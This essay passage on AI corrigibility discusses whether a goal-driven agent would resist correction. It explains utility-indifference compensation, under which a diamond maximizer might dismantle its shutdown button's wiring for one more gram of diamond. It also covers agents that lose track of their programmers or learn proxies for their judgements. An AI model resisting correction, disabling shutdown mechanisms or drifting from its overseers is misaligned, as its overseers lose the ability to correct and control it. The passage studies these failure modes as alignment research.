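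The argument is weaker for an agent with a patternless goal and only large-scale control. Every condition it can bring about has nearly the same expected utility, with or without a new goal, so it would lose almost nothing by either accepting or resisting correction. Its behaviour might therefore depend on differences far too small for anyone to predict. Better control over individual atoms would give it a stronger reason to keep its goal.

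An agent is corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it even when it has reasons to resist. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues also ask that it not deceive or manipulate its programmers, that it repair broken safety measures or at least report the damage, and that it make sure any new systems it builds can be corrected too.

One approach is to compensate the agent. If pressing a button would leave the diamond maximizer with 990 fewer tonnes of diamond, its designers add 990 tonnes' worth of utility to every outcome in which someone presses it. The agent then has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. It would take the button's wiring apart if it could make one more gram of diamond from the materials. The compensation is measured in the agent's own utility, so the designers could set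 it without knowing what a microscopic goal was about. They would still have to build it into the agent's decisions, and for a system that had acquired its goal by accident, this would be about as hard as replacing the goal.

Designers might hope to give an agent the concept of corrigibility directly. Wentworth says Yudkowsky hopes the concept is natural enough to translate even into very alien terms. But in his reply, Yudkowsky counts corrigibility, like human values, among the heavily reflective concepts, which he expects to translate worst. For example, what counts as manipulating a person depends on how people think and which kinds of influence they would accept.

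A more modest request is that the agent ask its programmers whenever it is unsure what its goal means, but this requires a stable concept of a programmer. In Arbital's example, an agent lost track of its programmers when its model of physics changed. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* shows that a similar problem can arise without such a change. Suppose an AI that models quantum fields learns to match a philosopher's judgements. It might do this by predicting what the philosopher thinks, or by predicting the sound waves in one part of the room or the contents of one computer's memory. These methods give the same answers while the philosopher sits in that room and types on that computer. Once the philosopher leaves, the AI can still predict the sound waves and the memory, but those predictions no longer have anything to do with philosophy.

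In the same discussion, another participant answers that someone could always be present. That would help, because the AI would then have to predict or consult a real person instead of an imaginary one. An agent that plans around people also has good reason to keep track of them, since people persist and many separate observations identify the same person. Its concept of a programmer would therefore probably match ours better than its concept of what the programmer would approve of. Designers could use this by having the agent find the actual programmers, ask whether they approve and wait for a reply. The agent could then act no faster than the programmers could answer, and they would have to understand the question.
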